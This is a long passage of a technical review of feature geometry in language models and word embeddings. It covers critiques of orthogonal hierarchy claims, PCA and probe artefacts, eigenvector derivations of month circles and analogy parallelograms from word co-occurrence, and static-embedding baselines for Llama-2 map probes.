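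In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran the same code on categories that should have no such geometry. They tested five groups of about 100 unrelated objects each, and a set of emotions in which they expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. They also replaced Gemma's trained token vectors with random ones. Right angles and simplices appeared every time, so they called the original findings "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

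Their simplest example is a vocabulary of six letters, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular and equally long, whatever they were before. (This ignores the subtraction of the mean, which would leave a cosine of −1/5 between each pair.) We can therefore write a as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), b as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and so on. We then invent two categories, "blegg" for a, b and c, and "rube" for d, e and f, and divide the bleggs into "lant" (a), "nant" (b) and "blip" (c).

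Under Park and colleagues' rule for lengths, the vector for "blegg" is the average of its members, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The step from "blegg" to "lant" is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with "blegg" is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. This result depends on using the average, because Golechha and colleagues' sum for "blegg", a + b + c, would give a dot product of −2. With the average, the predicted right angle appears even for meaningless categories. The vectors for "lant", "nant" and "blip" also form an equilateral triangle.

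Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. If we take one unit vector as the first axis, its cosine with a random unit vector is that vector's first coordinate. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√n. In three dimensions this is 0.58, but for n = 2,048 it is about 0.022. A cosine of 0.02 between two concepts in Gemma is therefore what we would expect if they were unrelated.

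The simplex claim is the weakest, because almost any four points in 2,048 dimensions form a tetrahedron. The only exceptions are sets of four points that lie in one plane.

The claim about parents and children is less trivial. If the vectors for parent and child were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the parent and the step to the child would be −0.71, not zero. In the six-letter example the cosine is zero because "lant" is part of "blegg", so both averages include the vector a. High dimensions alone therefore do not explain the result, but nested word lists might.

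In a reply to the criticism, Park conceded that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, but objected that the plot of joy and sadness did not include an estimated vector for joy. With that vector included, the cosine between the two emotions was 0.22, ten times the typical value for random directions. The positive cosine fits Park and colleagues' account, in which joy and sadness should share the component for their parent category, emotion, but it is surprising if opposites should point in opposite directions.

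The final version of the paper, from 2025, adds several controls. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines moved far from zero, as the calculation above predicts for unrelated vectors. They then shuffled the token vectors among the words but kept WordNet's word lists, and the right angles remained. The shuffle made "mammal" a random collection of vectors, but all of them still belonged to "animal" as well.

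An appendix explains why. Suppose a child category has A words, its parent has the same A words plus B others, and all the word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d. The dot product of the two averages is d/(A + B), and so is the dot product of the parent's average with itself. The dot product of the parent's average with the step from parent to child is the difference between these two, so it is zero. This extends the blegg calculation to categories of any size, and it supports much of the criticism because it shows that nested lists alone could have produced the original finding.

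Park and colleagues fitted each category on its own random 70% of words, so that the sample for "mammal" was no longer contained in the sample for "animal". The shuffled vectors now had cosines of around −0.2, close to the value expected for averages of random vectors (about −0.24 when the child category is half the size of its parent). The real vectors stayed near zero. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the words' meanings contribute to the right angles. Real mammal words resemble one another, so different samples of them have nearly the same average.

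Even so, some of the agreement follows from arithmetic. If the children together make up the parent, the parent's average is a weighted average of theirs, so the dot products between the parent and the steps to its children must have a weighted average of zero. Arithmetic doesn't require each value to be close to zero, so their small spread is informative.

Other controls provide clearer evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. Words left out of the fitting still lay close to their own category's vector, but not after shuffling. Shuffling also removed the similarity between the vectors of sibling categories such as mammal and bird. Park and colleagues also calculated that adding the plant-to-animal vector would shift the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. At the final layer, however, these shifts are dot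 products of the same vectors, so the calculation does not test the geometry independently.

The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues subtracted the mean but did not whiten, the cosines were no longer close to zero. They see this as a reason to prefer the causal inner product, while Golechha and colleagues think whitening creates the pattern. Yao and colleagues see the remaining disagreement as being about which inner product the claim should use. The vectors do contain information about categories, but the right angles are weak evidence that the model has a special way of encoding hierarchies, especially since Nava and Wyart obtained nearly the same angles from a model of word co-occurrence alone.

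### Arches from smooth series

Principal component analysis can turn a series with no particular shape into a smooth curve. For example, a random walk might start at a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions and take 100 small random steps. Neighbouring vectors in the walk are similar, and it has no other structure. Yet its first principal component traces half a cosine wave from one end of the series to the other, and the second traces a full wave.

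If t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, the two components are proportional to cos(πt) and cos(2πt). Because cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. The two components account for about 61% and 15% of the variance, so this arch looks like a faithful summary of the data. Later components are faster waves, which look like ripples in a three-dimensional plot.

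An arch of years is therefore good evidence that neighbouring years have similar vectors, but the bend itself needs no further explanation. A closed loop of months is more informative because the vector for December is close to the one for January, whereas a random walk ends far from where it began.

### Analogies that exclude the obvious answer

The standard test for word analogies calculates king − man + woman and finds the nearest word, but it usually excludes the three input words, which can hide a failure. Suppose "man" is at (1, 1), "woman" at (1, 1.2), "king" at (5, 1) and "queen" at (5, 2). The step from "man" to "woman" is 0.2 and the step from "king" to "queen" is 1, so the four points are far from a parallelogram. The calculation gives (5, 1.2), which is 0.2 from "king" and 0.8 from "queen". With "king" excluded, "queen" is the nearest remaining word, so the test counts it as correct.

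Ignoring "man" and "woman" and looking up the nearest neighbour of "king" would have given the same answer. Researchers can use this lookup as a baseline, and can also report the score with all words allowed. Fournier and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring how parallel the steps are, which is the property the parallelogram claim is about.

### Projections that can fit anything

Two linear probes with more weights than items can place the items in almost any two-dimensional arrangement. If we assign each month a random vector in 4,096 dimensions, some projection will almost certainly place the twelve months exactly on a circle in calendar order. Probes with fewer weights than items can also be misleading. If we fit the latitudes of 100 cities using 50 random numbers per city, the expected R² on those same cities is 50/99, or about 0.5.

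Several of Park and colleagues' plots have this weakness. Each shows words, including those used to fit the category vectors, in a plane or three-dimensional space that passes through those vectors. Mammal words gather at the "mammal" corner partly because they determined its position. Golechha and colleagues' random objects gathered at their corners in the same way.

Comparisons between two models have a similar limit. Yao and colleagues cite a 2019 result about measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation. Such a measure cannot distinguish two models if, in both models, there are at least as many dimensions as inputs and no input's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

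Testing a probe on items left out of the fitting removes most of this flexibility, since a probe fitted to random vectors does no better on new items than guessing the mean. The choice of items to leave out still matters, because a probe can place 1950 correctly by interpolating between 1949 and 1951, and Lyon by its resemblance to other French cities. Leaving out a whole decade or country makes it much harder to pass the test this way.

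## Predicting the geometry from word co-occurrence

If word statistics are enough to produce a circle of months, we should be able to calculate where the months will lie from word counts in a corpus, before looking at the vectors. This is now possible, at least approximately, for embeddings like those of word2vec, and we can work out small cases by hand.

### The table that word2vec approximates

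As word2vec passes through a text, it raises the dot product of the vectors for words that occur near each other, and lowers it for pairs of words drawn at random. Let x be the dot product for words i and j, P_ij the probability that they occur together, and P_i and P_j their individual frequencies. The pair contributes this amount to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

P_ij log(1 + e^(−x)) + P_i P_j log(1 + e^x)

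The first term falls as x grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when e^x = P_ij / (P_i P_j), so the best value of x is the logarithm of that ratio, which is the pair's PMI. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg published this result in 2014. If word2vec draws k random pairs for every real one, the best value becomes PMI − log k, the form given in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions* (2019).

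The vectors cannot match this target for every pair. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, but 200 numbers per word give only 2 million adjustable numbers. Training therefore produces a compromise, and Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which one.

Word2vec's vectors differ from those whose dot products come closest to the PMI table, as measured by squared error. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The fitted vectors solved 8.4% of a standard set of analogies, while word2vec solved 68.0%. The fitted vectors do poorly because PMI goes to minus infinity for pairs that almost never occur together, so the fit uses most of its capacity on those pairs.

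Karkada, Simon and colleagues instead approximated the loss itself. When x is small, log(1 + e^(−x)) is close to log 2 − x/2 + x²/8. With this substitution, each pair's loss becomes a parabola in x, and its lowest point is

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

M is the actual rate of co-occurrence minus the chance rate, divided by the average of the two. For moderate associations, it is close to PMI. For example, a pair that occurs together three times as often as chance has an M of 1.00 and a PMI of 1.10. But M stays between −2 and 2, so rare pairs can no longer dominate the fit.

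If every pair also has the same weight, training amounts to finding vectors whose dot products match the table M with the least squared error. The solution uses the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list φ with one number per word that only changes in scale when we multiply it by M, so that Mφ = λφ. The scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. Adding up λφ(i)φ(j) over all the eigenvectors (each scaled to length 1) gives back M_ij exactly, and the best approximation with d dimensions keeps the d largest eigenvalues. The vector for word i is therefore

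w_i = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i))

apart from a rotation of the whole space, which changes no distances or angles. The formula contains only word counts and the settings of the training method.

When training starts from small random vectors, it learns these components one at a time, beginning with the one that has the largest eigenvalue. Stopping early therefore has the same effect as using fewer dimensions.

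Vectors calculated directly from M solved 66.3% of the analogies, close to word2vec's 68.0%. The first three components of the word2vec embeddings corresponded to biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia, and the simplified model learned the same three. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) independently found that eigenvector-like calculations often give nearly the same result as word2vec.

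The proof assumes that all pairs have equal weight, which is only roughly true under word2vec's usual settings, and no formula is known for the best vectors under arbitrary weights. The proof also assumes one vector per word, while word2vec trains two, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. The close match in scores suggests that these simplifications matter little in practice.

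### Associations that depend only on the time between months

Calculating the eigenvectors of a table with thousands of rows takes a computer, and the result doesn't explain why the months form a circle. To explain the circle, Karkada and colleagues (2026) added an assumption about the text called translation symmetry, which holds if the ratio P_ij / (P_i P_j) for two months depends only on the time between them. January and March would then have the same ratio as June and August, and moving every month forward by the same amount would leave the table unchanged.

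They checked the assumption on 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, counting words up to 16 positions apart and giving more weight to closer pairs. The table for the months came close to the predicted pattern. Association fell roughly exponentially with the time between two months, counted across the new year where that is shorter. The main exception was how often a month's name occurs near itself. This has little effect on the shape, because adding a constant to the diagonal of a table raises all its eigenvalues equally and leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

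### Four seasons on a circle

Four seasons are enough to show how the symmetry produces a circle. Suppose M is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The list (1, 1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector because every row adds up to 1.9, which is its eigenvalue.

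The list (1, 0, −1, 0) contrasts winter with summer. The winter row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the other two rows give −0.9 and 0. The result is 0.9 times the original list, so the eigenvalue is 0.9. The contrast between spring and autumn, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue by the same calculation. The remaining eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

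To get the vectors, we scale each eigenvector to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue:

| | Constant (1.9) | Winter against summer (0.9) | Spring against autumn (0.9) | Alternating (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| spring | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| summer | 0.69 | −0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| autumn | 0.69 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.27 |

Subtracting the mean removes the constant column. The two largest remaining components place winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67). The seasons lie in order on a circle of radius √(2 × 0.9/4) ≈ 0.67, although the only information about their order in the calculation came from the similarities.

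The last column raises winter and summer and lowers spring and autumn, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues found the same shape in the months. The saddle shape explains why the loops that Modell and colleagues replotted in three dimensions weave up and down.

The circle depends on the similarity values. If every two different seasons had a similarity of 0.3, the last three eigenvalues would all be 0.7. The seasons would form a tetrahedron, and no plane would show them better than any other. If opposite seasons had a similarity of 0.5 and neighbours only 0.2, the alternating component would be the largest of the three, with an eigenvalue of 1.1, and the two circle components would drop to 0.5. Translation symmetry guarantees that the components are waves, but the slowest wave comes first only because similarity falls as the seasons get further apart.

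The same reasoning works for n items evenly spaced around any cycle. After centring, an item at angle θ has the vector

√(2/n) × (√λ₁ cos θ, √λ₁ sin θ, √λ₂ cos 2θ, √λ₂ sin 2θ, …)

where λ₁ belongs to the wave that goes round once per cycle, λ₂ to the wave that goes round twice, and so on. (If n is even, the alternating wave has no partner and lacks the factor of √2.) For the twelve months, the first pair of components gives the circle and the second gives ripples that repeat twice a year. Karkada and colleagues also treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word. The 365 vectors lay on looping curves with the frequencies and sizes that the formula predicts.

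### Years and states

Years don't wrap around, so the waves must fit between two endpoints. Karkada and colleagues solved the case in which the association between two years falls exponentially with the time between them. The components are still sine and cosine waves, but their frequencies are not whole numbers. As in a random walk, the first two components are roughly half a wave and a full wave, which together form an arch, and later components add ripples.

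An arch alone would therefore be weak support for the theory, but the theory also makes a more specific prediction. Karkada and colleagues estimated the rate of decay from the word counts, without using the embeddings, and this one number determined the predicted frequency and relative size of every component. For the years 1700 to 2020, the predictions agreed well with embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They usually got the overall scale wrong, because real co-occurrence tables have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, while the simple version of the theory assumes none are negative.

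The curve of years has small kinks at 1914 and 1940, which Karkada and colleagues attribute to the many Wikipedia articles about the two world wars. Here the embeddings reflect how people write about the years rather than the even passage of time.

For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built an artificial table in which the similarity of two states depends only on the distance between their centres. The states are unevenly spaced, so the table's eigenvectors have no simple formula, and the researchers computed them numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map. Word embeddings, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B showed similar patterns. This test is looser than the one for years, because the researchers chose the table's two constants by eye and judged the match by comparing coloured maps. But they report that the predicted patterns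 barely depend on the constants.

For a square grid of places, the theory predicts that the embeddings will preserve the grid's layout near the centre but distort it at the edges. Other researchers had seen this distortion in language models given random walks on a grid in their prompts.

### Why linear probes can recover coordinates

A linear probe can recover a coordinate from these waves because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. This is the idea behind Fourier series. In the simplest case that Karkada and colleagues analysed, with many items evenly spaced around a cycle, the best R² from the m slowest frequencies is

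(6/π²) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/m²)

This comes to 0.61 for one frequency, 0.76 for two and 0.94 for ten. A series with two ends can be much easier, because half a wave rises steadily from one end to the other, and its R² with a straight line is already 0.986.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on the Wikipedia vectors for the years 1900 to 2020. They fitted probes on 60 randomly chosen years and measured the error on another 60. As they added components, the error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate, but the error on the test years peaked sharply at 60 components, where the probe has just enough weights to fit its 60 training years exactly. Penalising large weights removed the peak.

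A linear probe should therefore predict dates or latitudes with a high R² from any set of vectors whose similarity falls smoothly with distance in time or space. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes show that the activations contain such an ordering, but the ordering could come from word co-occurrence statistics.

### Parallelograms from independent attributes

A similar argument explains the parallelogram of man, woman, king and queen. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes each word by a list of binary attributes, such as royal or common and male or female. It assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently, so the effects multiply.

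Suppose two words occur together 1.6 times as often as chance if both are royal or both are common, and 0.4 times as often if they differ. Sex multiplies this rate by 1.2 if the two words match and by 0.8 if they differ. "King" and "queen" then occur together 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as chance, and "king" and "woman" 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often.

Because PMI is a logarithm, these products become sums. Replacing "king" with "queen" therefore changes the PMI with "king" by log 0.8 − log 1.2, or about −0.41, and so does replacing "man" with "woman". The two replacements also have the same effect as each other on the PMI with any other word, either −0.41 or +0.41 depending on that word. The rows of the PMI table for these four words therefore form an exact parallelogram.

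The corresponding eigenvectors are the attributes. After centring, they place "king" at (0.83, −0.45), "queen" at (0.83, 0.45), "man" at (−0.83, −0.45) and "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45), which are the corners of a rectangle. Without the logarithm, changing male to female would lower a word's ratio with "king" by 0.64 for royal words but only 0.16 for common ones, so the table would contain no parallelogram.

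The Wikipedia data supported this. On the standard set of 19,544 analogies, Korchinski and colleagues found that vectors built from the logarithm of the ratio did better than vectors built from the ratio itself. The main eigenvalues of the Wikipedia PMI table also vary widely. They would be equal if meaning were spread evenly over all directions, as earlier theories had assumed in order to derive parallelograms.

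The full model assumes that a word exists for every combination of attributes, which is false. But when Korchinski and colleagues removed 85% of the words from an artificial vocabulary with 12 attributes and added random noise, almost all analogies still worked if the embeddings had a suitable number of dimensions. Each attribute affects so many pairs of words that the errors average out in the eigenvectors. With too many dimensions, the vectors include components that are mostly noise, and accuracy falls. Karkada, Simon and colleagues saw a related pattern in real embeddings. Steps such as "went" to "going" depended mainly on a few leading components, and adding more components eventually blurred the direction that these steps share.

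Independence is a strong assumption. A word like "bank" mixes several sets of attributes, and in real text the effect of sex on a word's neighbours may well depend on whether the word is a title, a job or a family relation. This could be one reason embeddings do well on some kinds of analogy and badly on others.

Words can be associated with seasons as well as with attributes like these. Karkada and colleagues combined both in one model and proved that if season and attributes affect co-occurrence independently, they occupy perpendicular sets of components. Embeddings can therefore contain a circle even when their largest components represent something else.

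### Trees from the same numbers

Rearranging the similarities from the season example gives a hierarchy. Suppose "flower" and "tree" have a similarity of 0.4, as do "bird" and "fish", while every plant has a similarity of 0.1 with every animal. The constant eigenvector now has an eigenvalue of 1.6. The contrast between plants and animals, (1, 1, −1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. The contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. After centring, the leading component therefore separates plants from animals, and the next two separate the members of each group.

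Nava and Wyart proved that this holds more generally. They assumed that the association between two words depends only on the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree. If so, and if every branch splits in two, swapping the two sides of a split leaves the table unchanged. This symmetry has the same role as shifting the months, and it implies that each eigenvector can be chosen either to depend only on a word's level in the tree or to contrast the two sides of a single split. If association is also positive and falls with distance, the main contrast for a higher split has an eigenvalue at least as large as the one for a lower split. The leading components therefore go from broad categories to narrow ones.

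They tested the prediction on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, using word2vec-style embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. In both, the leading components matched the theory much better than when the words were shuffled. Whitening the Gemma vectors had little effect on this result, though it did affect the right angles that Park and colleagues reported.

The shuffled baseline is weak, for the reasons given earlier, and Nava and Wyart excluded candidate words with several senses. Association falls steadily with distance only on average, and individual pairs vary considerably around that trend. Still, the theory predicts the order of the components, which is more specific than predicting that some hierarchy exists.

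Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful. Their results support only the weaker conclusion that usefulness is not needed to explain the geometry. Usefulness could still strengthen or preserve the geometry while a language model trains.

### Straight directions from gradient descent

The derivations so far explain geometry by regularities in the text. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) attribute more of the geometry to the training process. They studied next-token prediction. If f(x) is the activation after context x and g(y) is the unembedding vector of token y, the log-odds of "king" against "queen" are f(x) · (g(king) − g(queen)).

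Take the contexts that leave a person's sex open, such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a". Suppose that in all of them the model assigns the same odds of male to female, for royal and common words alike. Then

f(x) · [(g(king) − g(queen)) − (g(man) − g(woman))] = 0

for every such context. The two steps from female to male can differ only in directions that these contexts never use, so we get the parallelogram again, this time from the odds of the next token.

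Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real text will rarely satisfy such a strict condition. Their main contribution concerns contexts that effectively rule out a word. After "Her Majesty the", for example, the probability of "king" should be almost zero, which requires a very large difference in scores. Training can always reduce the loss a little further by making the vectors longer, so the loss alone doesn't determine their final direction.

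Gradient descent, which adjusts the vectors in small downhill steps, nevertheless settles on one. It favours the direction that separates "male" contexts from "female" contexts by the widest margin. This direction depends on the contexts, not on the particular word pair, so the vector differences between king and queen, man and woman, and actor and actress all turn towards it and end up parallel, even if the odds in the text differ from pair to pair.

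The proof covers only a simplified part of training, with a single concept and contexts that fully determine its value. In simulations with three to seven binary concepts and randomly generated dependencies among them, average cosines between steps for the same concept were 0.97 or higher. In LLaMA-2, steps for the same concept were only partly aligned. Their cosines were well below those in the simulations, but higher than those between steps for different concepts, which were nearly perpendicular.

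If Jiang and colleagues are right, training makes steps parallel even when the attributes are not independent, so parallel steps are weaker evidence about the text than Korchinski and colleagues' theory implies. But the model can learn which words differ in sex, or that March comes between February and April, only from the training data. The two accounts are therefore compatible. Gradient descent is part of both, since in word2vec it determines which approximation of the PMI table the vectors reach.

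Circles are harder to explain by training alone. The simulations show that training can produce parallel directions from almost any set of binary concepts, but it can arrange the twelve months in calendar order around a circle only if the data contains that order.

### How well the theory carries over to language models

The proofs about eigenvectors apply only to word embeddings, so the agreement with language models is an empirical finding. Some theory also supports it. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyses a simplified model of next-token prediction and finds that concepts again emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues also cite evidence that language models learn correlations between pairs of words before more complex patterns.

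The researchers' own test used Gemma 2 2B with short prompts such as "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The activations showed a loop of months and a rippled curve of years, both much like the predictions. They also differed from the predictions in ways that the word counts don't explain. Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For the US states, the researchers left out the largest component because it mainly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest.

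The way a clear prompt moves "May" back onto the circle also shows that the model uses more than the word's overall co-occurrence statistics.

A more fundamental problem is that the predicted circle in Gemma is also consistent with other ways of learning the months. The derivation goes from word counts to a table of similarities, then from that table to a circle, and the second step works for any table with the right symmetry. Suppose a network had learned the order of the months entirely from sentences such as "March follows February", and made its vectors more similar the closer two months are in the year. It would have the same table, and so the same circle, as a network that had only counted neighbouring words.

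Oddities specific to word counts, such as the kinks at the world wars, would separate the two better. If a language model's curve of years had kinks of the same size in the same places, it would be better evidence for co-occurrence than another smooth arch. If a model's years were evenly spaced where the word counts give uneven spacing, the theory would be incomplete.

### Where the symmetry comes from

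Even a complete derivation from word counts would not explain why the counts have this symmetry. Karkada and colleagues propose that it arises because the time of year affects how often a large part of the vocabulary is used. Each seasonal word, such as "ski" or "beach", is most common at one time of year and becomes rarer further from that date.

Suppose each word's frequency follows a cosine over the year, rising 80% above its average at the peak and falling 80% below it six months later. If words occur independently once the time of year is fixed, we can find how often two words occur together by multiplying their frequencies at each date and averaging over the year. Relative to chance, this rate is 1 + 0.32 cos(Δ), where Δ is the angle between their peaks. Words with the same peak occur together 32% more often than chance, words with opposite peaks 32% less often, and words three months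 apart exactly as often as chance. The rate depends only on the gap between the peaks, a property called translation symmetry.

In this model, the seasons affect what people write about, which shapes the word counts, and the word counts produce the circle in the vectors. Karkada and colleagues describe a language model's colour wheel as "a form of perceptual grounding" even though the model learned it from text alone.

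Neighbouring months also appear together in date ranges such as "from June to August", and a table built from date ranges alone could have the same symmetry without any information about snow or beaches. The circle survives in embeddings of moderate dimension when researchers remove the direct co-occurrences between months, so date ranges cannot be the whole explanation. For the states, the pattern could come from shared climate and history or from articles that list each state's neighbours. Both reflect real geography, but a network trained only on the lists would learn which states share a border but nothing about what the places are like.

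## Comparing a language model with static embeddings

If the similarity between place names falls smoothly with distance, a linear probe can recover coordinates from word counts alone. To find out how much of a language model's map this effect explains, researchers can fit the same probe to static embeddings of the same places and compare the scores.

### Maps from newspapers and novels

Researchers were making maps from text long before large language models existed. *Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) mapped 50 large US cities using a sample of three to five million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers. Two cities such as Memphis and Nashville may never share a paragraph in a sample that small, so the study used latent semantic analysis, a predecessor of word2vec that gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. It then arranged the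 cities in two dimensions so that those with similar vectors lay close together.

For the *Wall Street Journal*, one axis of this arrangement correlated with longitude at 0.61, and the other correlated with latitude at 0.32. The whole arrangement correlated with the real map at 0.53, compared with 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. These maps are poor, but they were made without the real coordinates, so they are weak evidence for both the distance claim and the decoding claim.

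In *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, Louwerse and Benesh (2012) extended the method to Middle-earth, using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth does not exist, so the novels' word statistics must follow the geography Tolkien describes.

In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) compared word2vec with the language models of the time on 3,527 cities. They measured how much each probe reduced the average error compared with a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates. With a linear probe, the reduction was 50% for word2vec, 56% for the large version of BERT (a model trained to fill in missing words) and 36% for GPT-2. With a small neural network as the probe, word2vec had the largest reduction, 67%. Average errors were 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes often found the right continent but rarely anything finer.

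### The case for a map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes were far more accurate. They built six datasets of names and titles and fitted linear probes with a penalty on large weights. On items left out of the fitting, at 60% of the way through the layers, R² was:

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
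| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines, date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A small neural network did little better than the linear probe, which suggests that the activations encode position almost linearly. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. Probes fitted without one type of place, such as natural landmarks, still worked fairly well on that type. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

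In *muddles about models*, Gary Marcus accepted Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their conclusion, arguing that a correlation with location is not a causal model of the world. In *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?*, Sebastian Ruder pointed out that much older models also produce map-like representations, and called for a comparison with them. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of earlier maps made from word statistics and word embeddings, but noted that those studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their own experiments did not include static embeddings.

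### The same test with static embeddings

Barenholtz ran the missing comparison with static embeddings, using the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's dataset, their training and test split, and the same kind of probe. The simplest baseline averages the static vectors of the words in a name, so "Caspian Sea" becomes the average of the vectors for "Caspian" and "sea". A second baseline uses Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia entity as well as for each word, so the country of Georgia and the US state have different entity vectors.

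Barenholtz also fitted new probes to Llama-2-7B and to Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model trained on less text. The Llama-2 scores came within 0.01 of the published ones. The table covers the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector:

| Representation | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R² for year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, word average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
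| fastText, word average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, word average | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

Word averages account for about half the variance or more. Entity vectors match Pythia on places and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2 on dates. An R² of 0.79 for coordinates could therefore come from either a language model or a fixed table of word associations.

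Entity vectors and Pythia have almost the same R² for places, but the median error in kilometres is twice as large for entity vectors. R² depends on squared errors, so one error of 8,000 kilometres lowers it as much as 64 errors of 1,000 kilometres. Pythia must place most cities more accurately but miss some by very large distances.

Vector size does not explain Llama-2's lead. Its activations have 4,096 dimensions and the static vectors have 300, but reducing the activations to their first 300 principal components lowered R² by only 0.01 or 0.02.

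To find the source of the signal in the static vectors, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names correlates with the places' coordinates. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", names of western places to words such as "Purdue" and "UCLA", and names of southern places to words such as "Mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to some of these words correlated with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45, even though none of the words is a coordinate.

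### How a high R² can hide poor ordering

A probe can get a nearly perfect R² for latitude even if it reverses the north-south order of the towns within each country. Suppose one country has towns at latitudes 9, 10 and 11, and another has towns at 49, 50 and 51. If the probe predicts 11, 10 and 9 for the first and 51, 50 and 49 for the second, the squared errors add up to 16. The squared distances of the true latitudes from their mean of 30 add up to 2,404, so R² is 1 − 16/2,404, or 0.993. Giving every town its country's average latitude would score 0.998.

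The real data have the same problem. Barenholtz built a predictor that looks up each test place's true country and predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any language model's score. Locating every place perfectly within its country could raise R² by at most 0.04.

Dates are an even more extreme case. Death years in the table's subset have a standard deviation of 482 years, while dates spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of about 29. Differences within a century therefore make up about (29/482)², or 0.4%, of the variance. A predictor that gets only the century right scores 1.00 after rounding.

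A score of 0.88 is therefore no evidence of order within countries, which has to be measured separately. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true coordinates, then correlated what was left. On the larger set of 6,690 test places, the correlation for latitude was 0.06 for GloVe, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.35 for Llama-2. For longitude, it was 0.05, 0.12 and 0.23. Within centuries, no representation had a correlation above 0.12 on the full set of test figures.

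When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. This discarded all order within countries, but it moved badly misplaced cities closer to their true locations, which improved the score more than losing the order reduced it.

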